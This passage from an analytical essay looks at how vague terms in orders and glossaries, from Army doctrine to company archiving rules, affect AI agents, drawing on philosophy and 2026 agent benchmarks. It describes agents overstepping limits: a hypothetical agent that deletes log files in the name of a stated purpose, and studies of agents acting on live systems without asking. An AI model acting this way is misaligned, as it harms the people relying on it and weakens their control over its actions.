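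The way the prompt introduced the new meaning mattered too.

| How the prompt presented the new meaning | Translations that used it |
|---|---|
| "Use this even if it conflicts with standard Mandarin" (paraphrased) | 84.5% |
| A plain dictionary entry | 82.0% |
| A rule of a newly documented variety of Mandarin | 77.5% |
| A rule in a language game | 71.7% |
| An instruction to ignore any new rule | 59.7% |

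Changing "means" to "may mean" reduced the overall rate from 75 to 57 per cent. Glossary compilers should therefore be careful with hedged entries, such as the Army's comment that a time constraint "usually" applies to "fix", because a model may respond to the hedge by using the word's ordinary meaning instead.

In the last row of the table, seven of the nine models still used the new meaning more than half the time when instructed to ignore it. When a glossary is revised, a note to disregard an outdated entry may therefore not stop an agent from using it, so it is safer to delete the entry from the agent's instructions.

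The apple and trading desk examples are both artificial, because a military definition usually narrows a word instead of replacing its meaning with an unrelated one. A model that reads "secure" in its ordinary sense will often do what the Army wants, and its mistake will show only where the two senses differ, such as when looters arrive. The contract questions are therefore a better guide to plans, even though their results are less clear-cut.

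Later text can also weaken a definition. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told the model Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, for 870 pairings of 30 words. For example, if "letter" was to mean "mouse", the model should finish "The cat chased the tiny gray ..." with "letter". On average, the instruction raised the probability of the required word from about zero to 59 per cent. Adding one more sentence that used "mouse" in the normal way then made "mouse" the likelier ending again.

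The experiment tested one fairly old model and measured its next word rather than its actions. But the same thing could happen in a long plan that defines "archive" on page 1 and mentions on page 10 that staff "archive" emails by clicking a button. A program could look for such loose uses before the agent starts work.

### Mistakes that models share

In Wu and Xiao's tests with invented vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash got wrong 78 per cent of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong. The figure would have been about 29 per cent if their errors had been independent. Some questions may be hard for every model, but the overlap still makes comparing models' answers a less useful way for a company to catch misreadings.

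Asking the same model again is not much better. DeepSeek got 229 of 761 questions wrong at first, and on 93 of these it gave the same wrong answer ten more times. Its stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether it had misread a familiar word. Models that agree on a word's everyday meaning can all miss the author's special one, and their answers may not look doubtful.

The author therefore has to supply some of the answers. Before any model sees the old customer records, the manager could go through 100 of them and mark the ones to archive. Several models could then sort the same records, first without the glossary entry and then with it. An error that disappears once a model has the entry was probably due to not knowing the definition. If the models agree with each other but not with the manager, they share a misreading. The manager could also mark the records again a week later without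 looking at the earlier answers. If the manager's answer on a record changes, that record is probably a borderline case, and a model's answer on it shouldn't be counted as an error.

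## Does precision remove vagueness or move it?

A definition replaces one word with several others, and any of those may be vague too. The U.S. Army defines "seize" partly through "clear", and "clear" partly through "organized resistance". If it is unclear whether two snipers with a radio count as organized resistance, it can also be unclear whether a unit has seized a village. Sceptics about glossaries can generalise from such chains and argue that if every definition consists of words and every word is vague, defining a word only moves the vagueness to other words.

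### Where the chain of definitions ends

In *Vagueness*, Bertrand Russell (1923) argued that all words are vague, including proper names. He gave the example of Ebenezer Wilkes Smith, a man he once knew, whose name he believed nobody else had ever had. Even this name was vague, because birth takes time and for a while it was doubtful whether the name applied to anyone yet.

Discussing Waismann's attempt to define "analytic", Shapiro and Roberts conclude that the definition can be no more precise than its least precise word. This is a sensible warning, but a vague word does not always make an instruction vague. "Guard the tall tower beside Bridge 4" contains the vague word "tall", but if only one tower stands there, it is still clear which tower to guard.

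Imocrante and Zanetti (2020) raise a different objection in *Why Open Texture?* They argue that it is circular to explain a concept's open texture by the open texture of the concepts in its definition, because this assumes open texture further down the chain without explaining how it got there. If a chain of definitions ended in a precise concept, there would be no open texture to pass back up.

Some chains of definitions do end in measurement. Shapiro and Roberts suggest calling a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. But the metre itself has been vague. In 1923 it was the distance between two marks on a rod in Paris, and Russell objected that the marks had a width of their own and that the rod's temperature was never quite uniform. Physicists now define the metre by the speed of light, so it no longer depends on the rod. A man's height still varies, however. He is about a centimetre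 shorter in the evening than in the morning, so a definition that omits the time of day leaves a few men near the threshold undecided.

The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, calls this remainder "definitional uncertainty". It comes from the limited detail in a quantity's definition, and in practice no measurement of that quantity can have less uncertainty than this. Mari (2006), in *On the Measurand Definition*, repeats the example of a bore's diameter. The word "diameter" may be enough for rough work but not for very accurate work, presumably because no drilled hole is perfectly round.

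Making a term precise can remove most of its vagueness and move only a little to another term. Suppose Unit A must search all ground "near" Bridge 4, and officers disagree about any ground between 200 and 800 metres away. The commander changes "near" to "within 500 metres of the centre of the bridge", and the officers can locate the centre to within a metre. The doubtful area falls from π(800² − 200²) to π(501² − 499²) square metres, which is 300 times smaller. The remaining doubt is about where the centre is.

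Other chains end in a list. If "live database" means one of six databases on a numbered list, the agent needs the current list and no further definition. Lawyers do something similar when they replace "home" with "domicile" and refer readers to a statute, although Shapiro and Roberts warn that nobody can be certain that this rules out every doubt.

### Waismann's incurable gaps

Waismann's claim that better rules can cure vagueness but not open texture does not depend on the regress. People know where the doubtful cases of "tall" are and can draw a line among them, but with open texture, as Shapiro and Roberts explain, they do not know where doubt will arise. Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size, or that comes back to life when a normal cat would stay dead. Nobody has drawn a line for such animals, and anyone who did would not have thought of the next odd case.

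Ogleznev defends Waismann by arguing that the possibility of vagueness is not a kind of vagueness, just as the possibility of error is not a kind of error. An editor can correct every mistake in a manual and still make a new one in the next edition. Imocrante and Zanetti cite a similar case, in which a committee could decide whether "bald" applies for every possible number of hairs and still not know what to say about a two-headed person with hair on only one head.

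Critics think Waismann misdescribed open texture. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025) traces the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein and prefers his version. It criticises Waismann for failing to separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge, for seeming to think that people draw boundaries only by definition, and for treating open texture as possible vagueness.

Two of these criticisms matter for plans. First, a drafter's failure to foresee a case is a gap in knowledge, and the words may decide the case anyway. Nobody in 1958 could have foreseen hoverboards, but a park rule against "anything with wheels that carries a person" would have covered them. A team worried about unforeseen cases can sometimes use a broad word instead of a long list. Second, the point about boundaries weakens the claim that there is no remedy, because people can draw boundaries in other ways. A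 commander can walk the ground with a lieutenant and point to where the task ends, so both may understand a limit that the written definition leaves out. An AI agent that receives only the written plan has no such help, so Waismann's picture may describe the agent's situation better than the lieutenant's.

It is also unclear how much Waismann proved. Imocrante and Zanetti examine three of his arguments. One is the circular appeal to the concepts in a definition. Another is that definitions hold only "other things being equal", and no one can list all the other things. The third draws on quantum mechanics. Imocrante and Zanetti conclude that these arguments show only that the empirical concepts people now use happen to have open texture, not that every empirical concept must.

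Mathematics offers cases in which open texture seems to have disappeared. Waismann thought that mathematical concepts never had any, but Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, argues that some of them once did. One is "polyhedron", a solid with flat faces. Leonhard Euler found that the numbers of corners, edges and faces obey

*V* − *E* + *F* = 2

For a cube, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A picture frame made from four mitred pieces of wood has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Either the formula that says the result is always 2 for a polyhedron is false, or a picture frame is not a polyhedron, and earlier usage did not determine which. Some mathematicians excluded such "monsters", while others looked for a more general theorem. Mathematicians eventually produced rigorous definitions that seem to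 leave no open texture.

Shapiro adds that there is no sharp answer to whether the rigorous definitions match what earlier mathematicians meant. Similarly, if a company tightens its glossary entry for "archive", there may be no sharp answer to whether an agent obeyed orders written before the change.

### When all the cases are known in advance

Mathematicians can close a concept because they control what it applies to, and so can the designers of games, databases and simulators. The simulator rule about when an enemy unit occupies a bridge is closed in this way, and so is a database column that can hold only "active" or "archived".

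Uncertainty returns when someone uses the model to act on the world. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) opens with a false alarm from 5 October 1960, when radar at the American missile warning station in Thule, Greenland, picked up the moon, which had just risen. The station indicated that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

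Smith argues that proving such a program correct could not prevent accidents like this. The proof compares the program with a model of the world, and mathematicians have a precise theory of that comparison, but Smith held that nobody had a theory of how models correspond to the world. The designers of the warning system, for example, had not allowed for radar reflections from the moon. Programmers can now prove much larger programs correct than the few hundred lines possible in 1985, but the proofs still only compare the program with a model.

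Smith's more ordinary example is a traffic light that detects waiting cars with a metal detector under the road. The controller's definition of "vehicle waiting" is exact, because the detector either sends a signal or does not. But bicycles often contain too little iron to set it off. When that happens, the controller registers an empty road, not a borderline case, and the cyclist is left waiting at the red light.

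A closed model can therefore lead to a definite mistake where a person would have hesitated. The risk is greater when an instruction concerns things outside the database. If the order is to archive inactive customers, the rows may misrepresent the firms and people they describe. There is less risk in an order to delete row 4,212, because it concerns the database itself, where the model and the world are nearly the same.

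### Precise rules that misfire

Precise rules cause such mistakes even when no computer is involved. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained why in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule serves a purpose, but whether it applies depends on a feature that only usually goes with that purpose. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs so that customers can eat in peace. Although everyone knows what a dog is, the ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out a guide dog that would have slept under the table, and under-inclusive because it lets in a man who shouts into his phone.

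A restaurant that bans dogs could define "dog" by genetic test and still turn away a guide dog. This problem is different from open texture. Thornton quotes Schauer's doubt about whether Hart was right to think that law has an open texture beyond that of its language.

Ogleznev repeats a proposed definition for Hart's rule against vehicles in the park: a vehicle is a mechanical device that carries people or cargo, makes noise and pollutes the air. This definition removes some doubt about whether roller skates count as vehicles, but it would also allow a sufficiently quiet electric car into the park. Hart left "vehicle" undefined, but the word clearly covered cars, so the added precision introduces an error in a case that was previously clear.

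Glossary compilers sometimes knowingly misclassify clear cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people judge a sharper version of a vague word by its simplicity, its usefulness and how much established usage it keeps. Drawing the line through borderline cases keeps more of that usage than drawing it through clear ones, but the best balance of these three sometimes excludes clear examples.

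Russell noticed a related trade-off in beliefs. The belief that a man is tall is more likely to be true than the belief that his height is between 6 feet 2 inches and 6 feet 3 inches, but the second belief is worth more if it is true. Instructions involve a similar trade-off. "Archive customers whose last order is more than two years old" is easier to carry out than "archive customers who have left us", but it is more likely to be the wrong instruction.

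### Counting the undecided and the wrong

A little notation makes definitions easier to compare. Let *d* be a definition and *C* the set of cases to which people will apply it. The definition sorts *C* into three sets:

- *Y*(*d*), the cases that clearly fall under it
- *N*(*d*), the cases that clearly do not
- *U*(*d*), the undecided cases, on which competent readers who know the facts and the definition can still disagree

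Suppose that the person who gave the order judges whether the action should apply to each case. The wrongly decided set, *W*(*d*), contains the cases in *Y*(*d*) or *N*(*d*) where the definition contradicts that person's judgment. Researchers can estimate *U*(*d*) by asking several readers, or the same reader twice, as in the elevator study that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites. They cannot find *W*(*d*) that way, because readers can share a misreading.

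The following example is invented. A company has 1,000 customers and wants to archive the records of the inactive ones. The manager reads every file and decides what should happen to each customer, but has no view on 20 of them, so no definition can be wrong about those. The company tries three glossary entries for "inactive customer":

- **Loose entry:** a customer who no longer does business with the company.
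- **Two-year entry:** a customer whose last order is more than two years old.
- **Amended entry:** the two-year entry, but leaving out anyone with a paid service contract and adding any firm that the official register lists as dissolved.

| Invented results for 1,000 customers | Loose entry | Two-year entry | Amended entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 120 | 2 | 15 |
| Archived by mistake | 4 | 45 | 5 |
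| Kept by mistake | 6 | 25 | 3 |
| No problem | 870 | 928 | 977 |

The two-year threshold reduces the number of undecided cases from 120 to 2 but raises the number of wrongly decided ones from 10 to 70. These 70 include a hospital that buys a scanner every eight years and pays for servicing in between, and a firm that placed an order last spring and then went bankrupt. Under the loose entry, 34 of the 70 had been decided correctly. The hospital was one of them, because nobody thought it had stopped doing business with the company.

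Whether the threshold is an improvement depends on costs. If an undecided case costs *u* to settle and a wrong one costs *w* to put right, the two-year entry is cheaper than the loose one when

2*u* + 70*w* < 120*u* + 10*w*

This simplifies to *w* < 1.97*u*. When an employee needs five minutes to settle a doubtful case, the threshold is worth having only if the average mistake takes less than about ten minutes to repair. That is plausible while the original records still exist, but not after the company has deleted them.

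A company that counted only disagreements would choose the two-year entry, because two reviewers would agree on 998 of the 1,000 customers. Neither would notice the 70 mistakes unless somebody compared the results with the manager's judgement.

### Is the amount of vagueness constant?

People who say that precision only moves vagueness may mean either of two claims. The strong one is that the amount stays the same. For any two definitions *d*₁ and *d*₂ that serve the same instruction,

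|*U*(*d*₁)| = |*U*(*d*₂)|

where the bars stand for the number of cases in a set, and the count covers the whole instruction and not just its verb. The weaker claim is that for every definition *d* there is some possible case in *U*(*d*).

The amended entry does not fit the strong claim, because it leaves fewer cases undecided than the loose entry and also leads to fewer mistakes. The numbers are invented, so they cannot show how often real companies achieve this. They do show that it is logically possible for a drafter to reduce both at once, so anyone who thinks the amount is constant needs evidence from real instructions.

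A better argument against the strong claim doesn't rely on invented numbers. The manager could mark each of the 1,000 customers as active or inactive by hand, then define "inactive customer" as any customer whose customer number is on the inactive list. That definition decides all 1,000 cases and is wrong only where the manager made a mistake. The same method works for any fixed, finite set of cases that someone has time to go through.

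A list can reduce the number of hard decisions the manager has to make, because a single decision about service contracts can settle the case of the hospital and dozens of customers like it. A sceptic would still be partly right to reply that the manager has only made the hard decisions earlier. Hart held that someone has to take responsibility for penumbral cases, and a list does not change that.

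The weaker claim still holds, because if an inactive customer on the manager's list merges with an active one next week, the list does not determine what to do with the merged firm. But one such case is enough to make the claim true, and the case may never arise. The regress and Waismann's arguments support at most this weaker claim, which gives a company little reason to go without a glossary.

Clarity is a more useful standard than precision. Shapiro and Roberts call a term precise if it is settled whether the term applies in every possible situation, and clear if it is defined well enough for the situations in which people use it. They think hardly any terms outside mathematics are precise, but a great many are clear. A glossary team can therefore ask whether readers can apply "archive" to the company's existing records, and leave improbable cases for later.

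### Borderline cases of "borderline case"

Counting the undecided customers required assuming that every case is either undecided or not, but "undecided" is also vague. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of twilight, which is borderline between day and night, but whose own beginning is just as hard to pinpoint.

A drafter cannot avoid a sharp line between yes and no by adding a buffer zone where the answer is neither, because the buffer needs two sharp lines, one on each side. The drafter also cannot simply forbid people to use the word in doubtful cases because, as Russell pointed out, nobody can say exactly where the doubtful cases begin. This problem is known as higher-order vagueness.

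Some philosophers think higher-order vagueness is an illusion. They point out that ordinary speakers never talk about "borderline borderline cases". Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that repeating "borderline", like repeating "million", is meaningful but confusing, so speakers avoid it.

A plan writer does not have to settle this, but should treat any count of undecided cases as rough. If one group of readers finds 120 cases and another would find 105, a new entry that lowers the count to 112 may not have improved anything, but a fall from 120 to 15 is large enough to take seriously.

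Buffer zones can still be useful because they put the lines where mistakes do little harm. Suppose the company archives customers after three years without an order, keeps those who ordered in the past year, and has an employee review the rest. If a customer falls one day on the wrong side of either line, the employee spends five minutes on an unnecessary check or misses one that would probably have changed nothing. With a single line at two years, one day determines whether the agent archives the records without review. Buffer zones take more staff time, so they suit actions that are hard to undo.

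### Sharp limits that nobody can find

All of this assumes that undecided cases have no right answer until someone supplies one. Epistemicists hold instead that vague words already have sharp limits, though nobody can discover them.

Epistemicists argue from ordinary logic. A one-day-old person is a child, and one who is 36,500 days old, or about 100 years, is not. So there must be some number *n* such that a person is a child at *n* days old but not at *n* + 1. Most people find this incredible, but epistemicists accept it because denying it means giving up some standard logical principles.

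The philosopher Timothy Williamson gives the best-known explanation of why nobody can find the limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that knowledge needs a margin for error. Someone who calls a person a child on the last day of childhood is right only by luck, since the same judgement a day later would be false, and a lucky guess is not knowledge. The limit depends on how a great many speakers use the word, which makes it as unpredictable as the weather months ahead.

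Critics reply that competent speakers seem to know there is no such limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hartry Field, who thinks no rational person could worry about having become old a moment ago.

Epistemicism would change how a plan writer describes a glossary more than how the writer compiles it. If it is true, the ordinary word "inactive" already has an exact limit, but nobody can find it. A committee that sets a two-year limit is then replacing the existing limit, probably with a different one, rather than filling a gap in the word's meaning. Whether or not epistemicism is true, readers of the plan need a limit they can look up, and research into the ordinary word would not have given them one.

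Stewart Shapiro has defended a rival view that is more awkward for plans. Imocrante and Zanetti describe his example of 2,000 cards in a row that run from green to yellow, with no visible difference between neighbours. A competent speaker can correctly call a card in the middle either "green" or "yellow", as long as the answer fits those already given for the cards beside it. If that is right, a reviewer and an executor can give opposite verdicts on a borderline case and both speak correctly. Since neither would have misunderstood the word, they would need a stipulation or someone with authority to settle the dispute.

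It is also easy to call a case borderline too soon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can find where a snake's tail begins by following the rib cage to its end, though the question sounds unanswerable. An agent should therefore check the facts before it reports that a case is undecided.

Epistemicists and most of their opponents give the same advice about belief in borderline cases. The encyclopedia's example is a ferry that is borderline seaworthy. Its owner does not know that it is seaworthy, and so should not believe that it is. This holds whether there is no fact to know or the fact cannot be known. In that case, the captain gets no instruction from "Sail if the ferry is seaworthy" but does get one from "Stay in port unless a surveyor has certified the ferry," although the surveyor may still find it hard to decide whether to certify it.

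## Purpose statements, questions and recorded rulings

No glossary entry settles every case, so somebody has to decide the rest. Suppose a lieutenant on the hill above Bridge 4 sees an enemy patrol crossing at two in the morning. The Army's definition of "secure" leaves it unclear whether Unit A must stop the patrol. The lieutenant can guess, look for a hint in the order, or wake a superior. A plan's writer can prepare for such cases in several ways, which differ mainly in who decides and when.

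| Method | Who decides the open case | When | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose statement | The executor | During the action | The author gives up some control |
| Definition for one order | The author | Before the action | The verb means something else in the next order |
| Compulsory slot | The author | Before approval | Time, and careless entries |
| Question | Whoever answers it | Usually during the action | Work waits for the answer |
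| Recorded ruling | Whoever maintains the glossary | After a first case, for later ones | The list of rulings grows |

### Why the commander wants the bridge

In a Marine order, the purpose is the part after "in order to". According to MSTP, the task and the purpose together form a unit's mission, and the commander's intent combines the purpose with a method and a desired end state. In paragraph B-2, the US Army advises adding a purpose to tasks that involve only friendly actions. This advice suits "secure" well because a unit can guard a bridge for many reasons, whereas an order to destroy a battalion makes clear what should happen to the enemy.

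Suppose the order had read "Unit A secures Bridge 4 until relieved in order to let the supply convoy cross on Friday". A patrol that crosses on Tuesday and leaves nothing behind would then matter little, but one that stops to lay mines would matter a great deal. Unit A still has no duty to hold back a flood, but a lieutenant who knows about the convoy will report a damaged pier at once. If the purpose were instead to cut off supplies to an enemy garrison across the river, the lieutenant should stop any patrol carrying ammunition.

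### Shattuck's 32 episodes

Lawrence Shattuck, a professor at the US Military Academy, studied whether subordinates can act on their commander's intent when events overtake their orders. The results appeared in the journal *Military Review* in 2000.

Four active-duty battalions took part. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack, then had a week to write a battalion order with a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to the battalion commander.

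Each of the 16 company commanders then received two reports about the battle. In one, something blocked the company from completing its task, but the company could still help achieve the battalion commander's wider aim. In the other, the company had completed its task easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders explained what they expected in each situation and later judged what their subordinates had chosen.

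They judged that the response matched their intent in 17 of the 32 episodes, or 53 per cent. Shattuck also gives a stricter count that excludes six of these. In three, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the right answer by coincidence. In the other three, the response differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". That leaves 11 matches, or 34 per cent.

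Shattuck thought the statements of intent always contained enough information for a good response. The successful company commanders referred to them, while the unsuccessful ones generally did not. Some of the unsuccessful ones also had other problems. One wanted to move a company with too little time, so the enemy would have hit its flank on the way. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for anywhere from a week to 21 months, but longer service did not seem to help.

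In some cases the battalion and company commanders disagreed about doctrinal terms. Shattuck gives the example of "delay". If the two commanders define it differently, the company commander may make the wrong decision. Shattuck doesn't report how often this happened, but the disagreements suggest that a purpose statement cannot replace a glossary. Commanders often state their intent in the same verbs they use for tasks.

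The study covered only 32 episodes. Even if they had been independent, 17 matches would fit a true rate of anywhere from about 36 to 69 per cent. They were not independent, since each company commander supplied two and only four battalion commanders judged them. A more serious limit is that no group received only the task. Every company had a statement of intent, so the 53 per cent match rate does not show how much the statements helped.

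Shattuck also describes a brigade commander whose written intent was mostly instructions to each unit. One unit was to "secure Hill 780" and "deny the enemy its use". When a battalion commander later asked for clarification, the brigade commander replied that another task force would not get through if the battalion got this wrong. Shattuck thought this reply was arguably a much clearer statement of intent than the written one.

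### Vague purposes and wanted discretion

Purposes have borderline cases too. "In order to let the convoy cross safely" does not settle how safe the crossing must be. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, call commander's intent "often nebulous". They explain that commanders deliberately keep the written part vague to give junior leaders flexibility. Much of the rest consists of expectations and limits that the commander has not written down.

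One of their training scenarios shows that a stated purpose can leave a decision open. The commander's intent is "Mission first. People always", with an instruction to help troops stay in contact with their families. A soldier deployed in Afghanistan is having marital problems. Another soldier, back from leave, saw the first one's wife flirting with several men in a bar and asks whether to tell him. Telling him and not telling him both seem compatible with the intent.

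But a vague purpose can still settle a case that the verb leaves open, as long as the case is not also borderline for the purpose. For example, mines on the roadway would clearly defeat the purpose of a safe crossing, even if we don't know exactly how safe the crossing must be.

Leaders and subordinates can also practise by discussing "what if" questions. Orvis and colleagues had 166 soldiers in 49 teams do this for 45 to 75 minutes, using two scenarios. Afterwards, the subordinates' answers matched their leader's significantly more closely than before. The study had no comparison group, so any long conversation might have had a similar effect.

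Commanders accept some vagueness because they want subordinates to use their judgement. Shattuck points out that an enemy with ten possible courses of action has a clear advantage over a unit whose superior allows it only one. But too much freedom can harm coordination. In the 1956 Sinai campaign, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave brigades a target, a route and a deadline, and left the rest to them. Once, an entire brigade watched while two others fought for an objective.

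Discretion is riskier with an AI agent that might treat a purpose as permission. If a company tells an agent to archive inactive customers "in order to speed up the database", the agent might find that deleting old log files speeds it up more. The company could let the agent use the purpose only as a reason not to act, though a lieutenant at a bridge usually needs more freedom than that. The agent could then set aside a record if archiving it would defeat the purpose, but could not do anything the verb does not cover.

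### Definitions for a single order

A commander who foresees a doubtful case can settle it with a phrase like MSTP's "By deny I mean...". For example, "By secure I mean also that no enemy patrol may cross" would answer the lieutenant's question before the patrol arrives. This takes one sentence and leaves the lieutenant less discretion, but it helps only with cases the commander has foreseen.

The extra sentence also gives "secure" a meaning that applies only in that order. A headquarters that copies the task into its own order may leave the sentence out, which would remove the duty to stop patrols. The commander should therefore first check whether another verb, such as "retain", already has the right meaning.

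If an order gives the commander's addition separately from the glossary entry, an AI agent receives two definitions of the same verb, and models often keep using a meaning they were told to ignore. The software that sends the order should therefore merge the addition into the entry.

### Slots that the author must fill

A form can block a plan until its author fills certain slots, such as the purpose. The right person then makes the decision at a convenient time, but an author in a hurry can type "as appropriate" in every slot.

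Such an entry may be worse than a blank. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from well-specified office, programming and tool-use tasks in several ways. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could be particularly harmful, because agents often made confident but wrong assumptions. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents may notice the problem more easily when the detail is simply missing.

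Another experiment seems to point the other way. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and in the others the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models with four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, in 20,160 runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions, but the researchers estimated how the agents would have done if every agent that asked had received the complete instruction. The figures are the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task and obeyed its constraints.

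| What was unclear | Ambiguous | Missing | Ambiguous, questions answered | Missing, questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0 | 12.5 | 31.6 | 36.6 |
| Context | 27.8 | 19.4 | 34.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints | 33.7 | 0.0 | 36.8 | 3.2 |

With the complete instruction, agents succeeded in 76.5 per cent of runs. When nobody replied, missing information was always worse than ambiguous information. With replies, a missing goal was less of a problem than an ambiguous one, presumably because an agent with no goal often has to ask for one. Missing information is therefore most tolerable where the executor can reach somebody who will supply it.

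The results for constraints are the best argument for compulsory slots. When the constraints were missing, agents completed 77.5 per cent of the tasks but complied with the unstated limits in only 4.7 per cent of runs. The low compliance is partly a result of the test's design, since agents were scored on rules that nobody had told them. But agents that received the complete instruction complied in 98.7 per cent of runs, so they could follow the rules once they knew them. Agents that weren't given the limits seldom asked about them, probably because an agent has little reason to ask about a rule it doesn't know exists.

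The company's form for "archive" should therefore include a slot for records the agent must leave alone. Any slot could also accept "Not decided: ask the records manager", so a busy author does not have to invent an answer.

### Agents that stop and ask

Asking a question lets somebody with authority decide once the facts of the case are known. This works only if the executor notices the problem and chooses to ask, and language models often don't. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models on questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60 to 80 per cent of the time. When the same models had to answer the questions, they asked for clarification in at most about 5 per cent of the ambiguous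 cases.

Agents that operate computer systems ask questions more often, but rates vary widely. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of model and harness on 2,208 versions of instructions for 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code project. The combinations asked questions in 1.7 to 44.5 per cent of runs. The model Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs with one harness and 10.5 per cent with another.

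The agents asked more questions as the target became less certain, but not consistently more as the intended action became vaguer. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent can see several branches and ask which one the user means, whereas a vague intention gives it nothing definite to ask about. This is mildly encouraging for glossaries, because a definition that moves doubt from the verb to the object may make agents more likely to ask.

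Agents that acted without asking often did harm. When the instruction named its target exactly, 67.9 per cent of the runs in which agents acted were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 8.6 per cent when the target was least certain. Agents were hardly more careful when a mistake would be serious, acting in 64.0 per cent of runs on shared or live systems and 65.5 per cent on contained ones.

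Asking questions helps agents when somebody answers. Pu and colleagues gave agents a simulated user who knew the missing details. The table shows results, as percentages, for four models on 100 tool-use tasks. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts worked.

| Model | Attempts in which it asked | Success without a user | Success with a user | Success with full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
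| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 47 | 78 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 42 | 74 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 39 | 71 | 87 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 44 | 65 | 93 |

GPT-5.2 asked most often but did not do best. On a set of programming tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked at all.

Many gaps become apparent only after work has begun. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, hid three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 90.7 per cent of the time with full information but 39.3 per cent when it had to decide what to ask. The test is strict because an agent must resolve every gap to pass and gets an answer only if its question is specific enough. Opus asked about 61 per cent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11 per cent when it had only the written task. A reviewer who asks an agent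 "Any questions?" before approving its plan may therefore miss most of the problems.

None of these experiments includes the newest models. In *AM-Bench*, where some agents used models from the summer of 2026, agents still asked for clarification in only 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of unclear runs with three harnesses, and 26.6 per cent with the fourth. Agents seem to do somewhat better in everyday use. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that its coding agent stops to ask on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it.

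Agents can also state an assumption and carry on. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details such as the time period from questions for research agents. Most often the agents did not notice, and when they did, they usually stated an assumption instead of asking. In three of four conditions, answer quality fell further when agents stated an assumption than when they noticed nothing. This doesn't show that stating assumptions is harmful, because the agents may have noticed mainly the larger gaps. A stated assumption is most useful to a reviewer before the agent acts on it.

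Questions also take up people's time. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was either sitting beside it, ready to answer, or a busy executive. It asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. Its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points with the attentive user and 16.7 with the busy one. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that extra questions can also fill an agent's working context with irrelevant information. The right balance is hard to find by prompting alone. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail, so the researchers trained models to ask instead.

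Whether the delay matters depends on the task. An agent can set 15 doubtful customers aside, archive the others and wait until morning for an answer. But the patrol on Bridge 4 will be gone before headquarters replies, so an answer would come too late.

### Rulings that amend the glossary

If nobody records the answer to a question, another agent may ask the same question next month and get a different answer. A company could therefore keep a list of rulings, each with the facts, the decision and the reason. One might read: "A hospital that has ordered nothing for three years but pays for servicing is not inactive, because the company still does business with it." The reason helps with later cases, such as a customer whose service contract expired last week.

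*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* describes how American agencies clarify vague statutes through guidance and advisory opinions, how legislatures amend them, and how courts follow earlier rulings (*stare decisis*). A glossary office could similarly advise an author before a plan goes out, rule on a doubtful case afterwards, and revise the entry when rulings accumulate.

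Recorded rulings don't decide every case either. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites Hart's view that when existing rules and precedents do not decide a case, a court has to balance competing interests. Values matter more when the new case differs in important ways from the old ones. Someone therefore still needs the authority to decide such cases, and it should not be the agent whose action is in question.

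A recorded ruling comes too late for the case that prompted it, but it may help a lot with later ones. If a question takes an employee five minutes to answer and recording the ruling takes another 20, the record saves time once it has settled more than four later cases. A mistaken ruling also affects later cases, so the office must be able to withdraw it. The office should also state whether a new ruling applies to plans that reviewers have already approved.

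Even one added constraint can make models plan much less reliably, so an agent might cope badly with a list of 80 rulings on one verb. The office should regularly merge the rulings into a short, dated entry. Rewording a rule can also make models apply it more consistently. The Army's main list of tactical tasks went ten years between editions, which is too slow for this purpose, so a headquarters would need the power to issue interim rulings.

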